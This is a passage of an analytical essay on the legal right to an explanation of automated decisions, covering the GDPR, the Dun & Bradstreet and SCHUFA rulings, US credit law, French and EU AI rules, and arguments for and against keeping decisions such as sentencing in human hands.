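Uber was fined almost EUR 825 million under that reading. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions, but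 better information would not have made the decisions lawful. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people, without waiting for a request, that it makes decisions of this kind. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether it does. In each case the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the decision-making for the person.

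### Whether this amounts to a right to explanation

None of those articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the following year that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding text, but it survived only in a recital. They also argued that Article 15 covers how a system works in general, not why it refused a particular person, because the "envisaged consequences" it mentions have not happened yet.

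Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it has to be good enough for that person to use their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that general explanations can be separated so neatly from particular ones. An applicant who knows how a fixed model turns facts into results, and which facts it had, can work out their own result.

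That is true of the three-line scorecard but much less true of the loan network, because a general account short enough to read would not tell applicants what happened to their files. On the narrower view, the lender could send every refused applicant the same leaflet, while on the wider view it would owe each of them a different explanation.

### A phone contract at €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk.

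CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved. The company claimed a trade secret and went to court. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had shown her a score that suggested very good credit. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at its prediction.

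That ruling was final, but the company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done what was required. CK sued again. This time the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company actually had to hand over. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
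- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (if everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same value, for example, she should know that).

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the score the company had shown CK was inconsistent with the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

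The EU Court of Justice began by comparing different language versions of the GDPR. The word "meaningful" appears as "useful" in some versions and as "relevant" or "important" in others, and the court decided that it covers all of these meanings. The Czech and Polish versions refer to the "procedure" and "principles" behind a decision where the English has "logic". The court concluded from this that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

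The Court of Justice also looked at the right's purpose, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision or give their view of it if they don't understand the reasons for it. It therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The Court cited recital 71 in support, though the right itself comes from the binding text of the article.

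An organisation cannot satisfy that right by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This is close to the argument that disclosure is not explanation. Neither the lender that posts all 50,601 numbers nor the clerk who writes out fourteen hours of multiplication has complied. The judges added that an operator must still explain when its system is complex.

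The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. They didn't say that this kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation, would be enough in every case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states the general requirement slightly more fully: people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them.

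Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, criticise the court for denying consumers the formula. Most people could not use it, but a specialist could audit the model for them or simplify it with mathematical tools. The judgment may be less restrictive than they suggest, because the court said only that the "mere" communication of a formula is not enough. Still, the judgment doesn't entitle CK to the formula, and she could not check a counterfactual without some access to the model.

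The ruling is weakest on verification. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it. The ruling requires the company to describe what it "actually applied" and to explain why its real assessment differed from the one it showed her, but gives her no direct way to check that the company has done so truthfully. She can check the personal data that went into the assessment, but depends on a regulator or a court to check the rest.

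### When the company claims a trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a regulator or court must weigh the applicant's interest in access against the interest in secrecy in each case. A company that thinks the information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant sees.

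The expert's list of other people's scores would go through this procedure, so a judge could compare CK's score with those of similar customers without CK learning who they were. The procedure also suits a neural network fairly well, since the judge could have an expert run the network to confirm that the company's explanation is true.

An Austrian court soon applied the new procedure to another complaint. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court rejected a credit agency's trade secret claim because the agency had never specified what was secret or submitted it for review, despite the judges' repeated requests. The agency had also denied making automated decisions. The court gave it four weeks to explain its scoring.

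Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a counterfactual explanation than to withhold the formula. Langenbucher and Bauer observe that explaining why one person got a particular score doesn't usually reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model. A competitor could collect thousands of these explanations and try, but a refused customer who receives only one is no threat to the secret.

### Scores bought from another company

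CK had asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation, although the phone company had refused her. She could do so because of an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score of someone's ability to pay can itself be an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract.

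Otherwise the applicant could easily get no answer from anyone. The bank would know that the score was too low but not how the bureau had calculated it. The bureau would know how, but would say that the bank had made the decision.

The case then returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The applicant had asked for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a sign of significantly increased to high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must say which data it used, including any about the applicant's neighbourhood, and why they help predict repayment. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by their influence on the score and explain how changes in those factors would alter the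 score. It need not reveal its formulas or comparison groups. The court gave permission to appeal.

SCHUFA had by then announced a new score with twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion has a published number of points, so consumers can add up the total themselves. The judges found that the bureau had no legitimate interest in keeping the old score secret when it planned to publish the new one in full. A scorecard of this kind also makes it easy to write the explanation the court ordered, which companies may want to consider when choosing a model.

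### What a lender with a neural network could answer

If an applicant in Vienna asks the lender with the 50,601 numbers why it refused a loan, then under the ruling the lender cannot answer by sending the numbers or by saying that the network is too complicated. It also cannot lawfully give plausible reasons written by a language model if those reasons did not influence the result, because it must explain what it actually did.

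The lender could instead write something like: "Software made this decision using the 50 facts listed below. It estimated a 14% chance that you would default, based on the records of past borrowers, and our limit is 10%. The estimate would have been under the limit if you had missed one payment instead of two, or if you had £3,000 less card debt."

Every sentence in that letter can be true, and the applicant can learn from the last two whether correcting the missed payments would be enough, which is a serious advantage if they want to contest the refusal.

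It is less clear whether the letter describes the "principles" behind the decision. It identifies two changes that would have led to approval but not the rule that connects them, which the lender doesn't know either. A national court that takes the suggestion about counterfactuals at face value would probably accept the letter. A court that follows Wiesbaden would want the factors in order of influence, which is difficult to provide for a neural network because LIME, SHAP and other methods can rank the same factors differently. There may be no single correct ranking. The lender could name the method it used and explain what the ranking measures, but it could hardly claim that the order was a fact about the decision.

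A lender can also mislead an applicant with true counterfactuals. Suppose the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £4,000 more or lived in a different district. The lender has an obvious motive to mention only the income. Langenbucher and Bauer warn about such selection, which is hard to detect without access to the model. They propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should examine the model and produce the explanations in a standard form. This would cost money, but it would deal with the worst weakness of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

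Even an honest lender might be unable to explain some refusals both briefly and accurately. It might take 40 facts to account for a refusal, and the applicant might have to change at least a dozen of them at once to be approved. The judges did not discuss this situation, but they allowed no exception for complexity, which implies that the lender should not have left the decision to that network. It would need a model it can explain, or a loan officer who actually makes the decision.

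### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

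The official commentary on the regulation explains how to pick reasons from a scorecard. One method compares the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the items on which the applicant fell furthest behind. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. The commentary accepts either. Here are both, applied to the card with a pass mark of 25 and made-up averages:

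| Item | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Years at one address | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 26 | 51 |

Under the first method, the applicant lost 5 points on missed payments and 4 on income, so missed payments come first and the address isn't a reason. Under the second, the applicant lost 16 points on income, 15 on missed payments and 2 on the address. The lender can lawfully send either list, even though anyone can follow the card. Part of the disagreement between explanation methods therefore comes from the choice of whom to compare the applicant with, not from neural networks.

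The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. An American letter may therefore list only "delinquent credit obligations" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". The lenient lender and the strict lender could send the same letter. The European suggestion of a counterfactual gives the applicant more information on this point.

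In other respects the American rule is stronger. It applies whether software or a person refused the loan, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated. It has no special procedure for trade secrets, because a list of reasons reveals so little. Every refusal routinely comes with a letter giving the reasons, so people don't need to know that they have a right to ask about "the logic involved".

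In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied the rule to complex models and told lenders that not understanding their own models was no defence. It also doubted that post-hoc explanations would always be enough, since they are approximations and a lender has to be able to confirm that they are accurate. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders may not simply tick the closest reason on its sample form. For instance, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

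Guidance of this kind has become less dependable. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice and said it would issue guidance only where necessary. But a borrower's right to reasons comes from an Act of Congress and a binding regulation, which apply with or without guidance. Neither makes an exception for models that the lender cannot understand.

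### France's limit on algorithms that revise themselves

France's Constitutional Council went further than either of these in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, though only for public bodies. Parliament had passed a law that let officials base administrative decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. Opponents argued that officials would give up their power to machines whose rules nobody had set.

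The Council upheld the law because of its conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it cannot do that without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which must then decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. An algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, may not be the only basis for a decision.

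The official in charge must also control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it dealt with their case. The Council therefore concluded that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the official's control and approval.

A welfare agency could copy the lender's network and freeze its weights after training, so that the network no longer revised itself and an official could test and approve each new version. Even with that approval, the agency would fail the condition from which the Council derived this limit if the official could not explain in intelligible terms how the network dealt with a claimant's file. It seems fair to read the decision as excluding naturally opaque systems more generally, although the Council named only self-revising ones.

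French law treats the lack of an explanation as a reason not to automate a decision, whereas American law treats it as a failure to send a proper letter explaining the decision. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because a lender that can never write a proper letter cannot lawfully keep using the model. But an American lender may start using a model before it knows whether it can explain the decisions, while a French agency must be able to explain them before it starts.

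### What was changing in December 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will mainly be used when a human made the decision with a system's help.

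The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone its main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for credit scoring. The postponement covers the sections that classify and regulate those systems, but not Article 86. A refused borrower could therefore already have the right on paper while the lender argues that the rules deciding which systems count as high-risk don't yet apply, and a court may have to settle the dispute. A simple scorecard may not count as AI under the Act, but borrowers who can add up the points themselves have the least need for the right.

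In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have rewritten the article to list when a system may decide alone. It would also have clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That would have helped the lender, which currently has trouble showing that it needs a network to make decisions that loan officers made for decades.

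The member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the first compromise text in the Council, where governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft in Parliament from June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties side.

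The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on pseudonymised data, AI training and cookies, but mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has its own position, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the existing Article 22 and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling continue to apply.

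Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. In Rijo's summary, the new articles permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the applicant consented. It must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take account of it when deciding how much applicants must be told.

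### Which rules still apply when a person decides

Many of these rules apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by putting a person in charge of the decision. The table sorts the rules by what they require and shows which ones still apply in that case, assuming the person really considers the case.

| Rule | What it mainly does | Still applies if a person decides? |
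|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 (the logic involved) | Requires disclosure | Generally no |
| French duty to reveal the use of an algorithm (public bodies) | Requires disclosure | Yes |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Requires explanation | Generally no |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Requires explanation | Yes |
| AI Act Article 86 | Requires explanation | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Forbids the decision, with exceptions | No |
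| French decision 2018-765 DC (public bodies) | Forbids the decision if the system revises its own rules | No |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Permits the decision with safeguards, but restricts the use of sensitive data | No |

A European lender could therefore avoid most of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a loan officer make the final decision, but not if the officer signed whatever the network recommended. A credit bureau that supplied the score might still be subject to those rules, because under the SCHUFA ruling the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Once Article 86 of the AI Act applies in full, a refused borrower will be able to ask what part the network's estimate played, even if a loan officer read the estimate and decided the case conscientiously.

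## Arguments for keeping some decisions in human hands

The French rule on self-revising algorithms makes some decisions human-only, meaning that law or policy requires a person to make them. It reserves these decisions for officials because an official who had lost control of the algorithm could not explain the result. Chesterman's third response to natural opacity similarly suggests that perhaps machines should not make decisions that nobody can explain.

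### The argument from opacity

In outline, the reasoning is:

- Whoever makes this decision must be able to explain it to the person affected.
- Nobody can explain this system's decisions.
- So this system may not make this decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is well supported when the decision is made by a court or an institution people can't avoid. But the conclusion is narrow, because it excludes only one system from one kind of decision. If the lender replaced its neural network with the old points scorecard, the argument would not rule out letting the scorecard refuse applicants without a loan officer involved. It would, however, rule out a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch and can't explain why.

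The conclusion may also be temporary. If researchers found a quick and accurate way to turn the network's calculations into reasons, the second premise would be false and the argument would no longer support the ban. Anyone who still objected to a machine sentencing Eric Loomis would then need a different argument.

A House of Lords committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. For deep neural networks, the committee said, this might mean delaying particular uses until someone found a solution. It wanted AI to stay intelligible even if that made it less powerful and accurate. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, the government replied that too much emphasis on transparency might deter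 the development of deep learning, and that in healthcare the likely benefits also had to be considered. The committee's test depends only on how much a decision affects someone. It therefore applies equally to a scan that finds cancers and a program that sets prison sentences, although patients and defendants need explanations for different reasons.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general demand that AI explain itself. What creates the need for an explanation is the decision and the harm it could do, whatever kind of thing makes it. A demand aimed at AI as such would also block many low-risk uses where nobody needs reasons. So far this is compatible with the argument from opacity, which also starts from the decision. The catch in the title is more troublesome:

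- An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether the considerations it cites are acceptable.
- To tell that, they must already know which considerations are acceptable for this decision.
- If they know that, programmers can write those considerations into ordinary software.
- So wherever an explanation would be useful, nobody needs machine learning.

The argument is weakest in its step from knowing which considerations are good to programming them. People can often recognise a bad consideration when they see it without being able to list the good ones beforehand, let alone say how much each should count. The doctors who read the pneumonia model saw at once that asthma should not lower a patient's risk, but they could not have written the rest of the model themselves. A modern scorecard is another counterexample, because people choose and vet the items while data on past loans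 determine the points. Robbins's catch does apply to a lender that already has a complete and satisfactory rule for granting loans, since that lender has no reason to train a network.

### Delegation

An official who lets an automated system make a decision may be breaking the law, even if the system explains every decision in plain and accurate language. Chesterman suggests that traditional administrative law could be a more effective remedy than transparency, and two of its rules apply here. An official who cannot legally delegate a decision to a third party should not be able to delegate it to an AI system either. And an official who has discretion must actually use it. A housing officer who always follows a system's score breaks this second rule, even if the score is a simple sum that every tenant can check.

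Neither rule depends on opacity, so both would still apply if explanations improved. Chesterman also compares an official who cannot explain a decision to one who has delegated it, and that argument does depend on opacity. If the official can't give reasons, a court reviewing the decision may not be able to tell whether the official considered the factors the law requires and ignored those it forbids.

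Rules on delegating official decisions provide only a limited argument for keeping those decisions in human hands, because a legislature can authorise automated decisions, as the French parliament did for many administrative ones. The rules establish whose permission an official needs, but they don't show that a legislature would be wrong to give it, and they don't bind private banks.

### Weizenbaum on judgment

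Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that some permissions would be wrong. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. It alarmed him that some psychiatrists saw it as the start of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled a debate in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because there are things computers ought not to do whether or not they can. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but held that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept. His reasoning was roughly this:

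- Some decisions, such as a judge's or a therapist's, call for an understanding of what matters to people.
- People gain that understanding by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people to depend on.
- A computer has not lived such a life, however much information it holds.
- So computers ought not to make those decisions.

Neither better explanations nor better results would affect this argument. But its claim about where understanding comes from is open to doubt. Judges regularly sentence people whose lives are nothing like their own, and learn about those lives from reports and testimony, which a computer can also process. Weizenbaum could answer that a judge who has never been poor has still been frightened or ashamed, and can use that experience to understand someone who is poor. Even so, a defendant might ask why the judge's inner life matters if a computer would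 give the same sentence.

Noto La Diega (2018), in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, gives a more lawyerly version of the argument, with the judge as the model decision-maker. Applying a statute always involves interpretation, and nobody can tell in advance which cases will be easy. When the British Parliament banned psychoactive substances in 2016, the debates showed that it meant to include the drug poppers, and some police forces seized them. Poppers turned out to be legal, because the government's advisers said they affect the nervous system only indirectly.

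Noto La Diega concluded that algorithms could not replace judges. That conclusion is much less convincing now that a language model can competently argue either side of the poppers question. Whether machines should replace judges is a separate question, and it remains open because someone must still choose between the two readings and be accountable for the choice.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

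The defendant's question about the judge's inner life gets a political answer from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They decline to argue that humans catch errors that machines miss, because they expect that argument to weaken as the technology improves. They argue instead from what they call role-reversibility:

- In a democracy, citizens rule themselves, so when some of them judge another, the judgment should be an exercise of self-rule.
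- It is self-rule only if those who judge could also find themselves judged in the same way.
- A machine cannot be accused, tried or imprisoned.
- So a machine's verdict is not self-rule, even if it is correct and perfectly explained.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone today could be tried next year by other jurors under the same law, and so has a reason to be careful about what counts as proof. They add, only half seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can be defendants too.

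Some reversals are very unlikely. A wealthy judge, for example, will probably never be charged with benefit fraud. The argument can allow for this by ignoring the odds and requiring only that anyone who dispenses justice be eligible to be subject to the laws they apply, which is how a Jotwell review of the article states the requirement. But this protection is rather weak, since formal eligibility may do little to make the wealthy judge imagine being poor.

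In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the aim is to stop officials from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, it might be enough that a sentencing program can be used to sentence the legislators who approve it.

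That would restrain the people who write the rule, but nobody who could be put on trial themselves would consider the particular defendant. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that this matters because role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program could reduce one sentence in twenty at random, or every sentence for a parent of small children, but it is at least plausible that neither a lottery nor a rule amounts to mercy.

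The role-reversibility argument covers much less than the whole legal system. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson can imagine robot defence lawyers and perhaps robot prosecutors within decades, provided that a human judge or jury makes the final decision. The argument also does not help someone who is refused a loan, because the bank is not exercising self-rule on anyone's behalf.

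### Huq's four groups of objections

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Aziz Huq, 2020) makes the fullest case against a general right to a human decision. Huq argues that every machine decision already involves humans in one sense, because people choose the system's training data, target and settings. The right therefore makes sense only as a demand that a human act after the machine has classified a particular person. Huq considers whether four groups of objections to decisions by the state could justify that demand, and finds that none supports a general right.

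Some objections to automated decisions concern their accuracy. Huq answers that the law entitles people only to a process with an acceptable rate of error, not to a correct decision, and that machines usually make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do.

A larger group of arguments concerns the interests of the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or to give reasons. Huq doubts that taking part has much value by itself. Defendants mostly speak through lawyers, and a hurried official who airs a claimant's failings in public may be more humiliating than a machine. Giving reasons is more important, as shown by the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

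Huq's reply is that a right to human review would also help people whom the machine had refused correctly. Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a program refuses housing aid to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 300 appeal:

| | Appeals | Share that succeed | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Rightly refused | 260 | 20% | 52 |

The reviewers correct 32 errors and make 52 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 120. Appeals would reduce errors only if the reviewers wrongly reversed fewer than about 12% of the correct refusals. Huq also expects wealth and education to influence who appeals. If so, the 60 wrongly refused people who never appeal may be the ones who most need the housing.

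The example depends on counting all errors equally. If leaving someone wrongly without housing aid is twice as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't qualify, the harm falls from 200 units to 188 (2 × 68 + 52), and the appeals are worth having. Huq is right that wrongful grants cause harm, including to others who need the same housing. But whether human review does more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of error is, and an error rate does not measure that.

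Other objections concern how the state ought to decide, for instance that it should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq points out that police often stop people, and the US Supreme Court often refuses to hear cases, without giving reasons, and that a program's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. As for individual treatment, governments rely on population statistics when they require seat belts or vaccines, and Huq sees no general objection to predicting a person's behaviour in the same way.

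Huq sees a problem with using statistics to establish what someone did. Suppose the cameras on a street fail, and past records show that 90% of the cars there overstay. A city that fined every driver would be right nine times out of ten. But drivers would be fined whether or not they had overstayed, so the fine would give them no reason to obey. Huq treats this mainly as a problem for the state, which wants to deter people. That seems to understate the complaint of drivers who left on time, because nothing they did could have spared them the fine.

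The remaining arguments concern effects on society. Cheap machine decisions may lead the state to intervene more often, give more power to organisations that hold a lot of data, or stop the law from developing case by case. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks scattered individuals exercising a right to a human decision would do little about them, and that breaking up concentrations of power would be more direct.

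Huq nevertheless thinks machines should not decide where there is too little data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. Huq calls these limits practical constraints, not rights, and the last one rules out machines for much of what courts do. On the hardest cases, Huq is therefore closer to the defenders of human judgment than the argument against the right suggests.

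### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. "Well-calibrated" here means more than statistical calibration. A system qualifies if its training data are sound, it performs as well as common industry standards require, and it respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves the details of those last three to later work.

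Psyche's short essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* takes the same position and describes harm that such a right might have prevented. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015, its algorithm labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels, roughly 34,000, were wrong. Penalties helped raise the agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million. The essay argues that mandatory audits or an ombudsman would enforce the right better than individual lawsuits, because complaints give only a partial and possibly distorted picture of a system's errors.

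An audit would surely have exposed MiDAS, and it would have protected claimants who never thought of appealing. An audit does much less for someone when a good system makes a mistake about them. On Huq's view, the main question in Catherine Taylor's case is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and an error does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. That may be true of the original refusal, but it is harder to accept once she has pointed out the mistake in her file and nobody will look at it. A legal system can both require audits and hear appeals, and Huq's argument against appeals is much weaker when the person has evidence that a particular fact is false.

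### Comparing humans with machines

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese (2024), a scholar of regulation, turns Huq's conclusion into a general test by asking whether the human "algorithms" behind individual and collective judgments do better or worse than digital ones. If a machine does better on the measures that matter, there is at least an initial case against a right to a human decision. People may not even want a human to decide. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are apparently more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

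Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found far fewer.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people are often unlike deciding whether a pipe is defective, which a crew can check by digging up the pipe. They object to treating a machine as a human decision-maker without the faults, because the two decide differently. Machines give less weight to things that can't be counted. A college choosing students may want consistency, room for unusual talents and a balanced class all at once, and has no formula for trading these off.

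The clearest example is the difference between guilt and punishment. Whether someone committed a crime can have a correct answer, but how long their sentence should be may not, because that depends on what punishment is for. Even the chance of reoffending, which the judge is trying to predict, depends partly on the sentence, because prison changes that chance through training, other inmates and the welcome people get on release.

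Solove and Matsumi also find some value in human inconsistency, because a biased program affects every defendant, while a biased judge affects only some. But auditors can detect and correct a uniform bias more easily than one scattered among dozens of judges.

Coglianese's test works only where people agree on how to measure success, as they do for the pipes but not for criminal sentencing. Coglianese partly accepts this, allowing that machines may do worse at fundamental value choices. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many decisions contain such a choice. Solove and Matsumi find one in nearly every important decision about a person. Even if they are right, machines could still do a good deal. A legislature could openly decide how much the risk of reoffending should count, which is the value choice, and leave the prediction to a program. That choice would then get more scrutiny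 than it does when a judge weighs the risk privately.

### Contesting, opting out and excluding

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for several rights. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three:

- A right to contest lets a person take a machine's decision to a human reviewer.
- A right to opt out lets a person choose a human decision-maker instead of the machine.
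- A right to exclude keeps machines out of a certain kind of decision altogether.

The paper reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some right to a human decision, but their versions differ. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights proposed an opt-out where appropriate. Article 22 of the GDPR combines a right to contest with something close to exclusion, at least as regulators read it.

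Contesting, opting out and exclusion each need a separate argument. Catherine Taylor's case supports a right to contest, because she had a factual error to correct. A claimant who finds machines degrading has grounds to opt out, just as one who finds officials degrading has grounds to stay with the machine. Only the arguments from delegation and role-reversibility, and Weizenbaum's argument, support excluding machines from a decision, because they apply even if the person affected would be content with the machine. Huq's calculations about appeals count mostly against contesting and opting out. They do not weaken the role-reversibility argument, which does not depend on humans being more accurate.

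The paper also warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. This problem is most serious for rules that exclude AI from a decision. A reviewer who hears an appeal at least has a separate task, but a rule that a judge must set the sentence means little if nobody can tell whether the judge or the program set it.

Adams-Prassl is more sceptical in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), which examines the reasons given for the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. The paper proposes protecting human agency by other means, with people involved before, after and above the loop, whether or not they are also in it. For the lender, this could mean that people decide whether to use a network at all, hear complaints about its refusals,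 and monitor its overall results.

This objection is persuasive against a general right to have a person beside every machine, but less clearly so against excluding machines from a short list of decisions. Even if a city had people work before and after a sentencing program and supervise it, a program that could never be sentenced itself would still be sentencing the defendant.

### Four decisions

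The arguments do not all apply to the same cases. For each decision, the table shows whether the person affected needs to know the reasons, whether citizens are judging a fellow citizen, and whether there is an agreed way to tell who decides better.

| Decision | Needs reasons? | Citizens judging a citizen? | Agreed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Yes, but simple ones | Barely | Yes |
| Reading a tumour scan | Evidence of accuracy matters more | No | Yes |
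| Child custody | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Only for the prediction |

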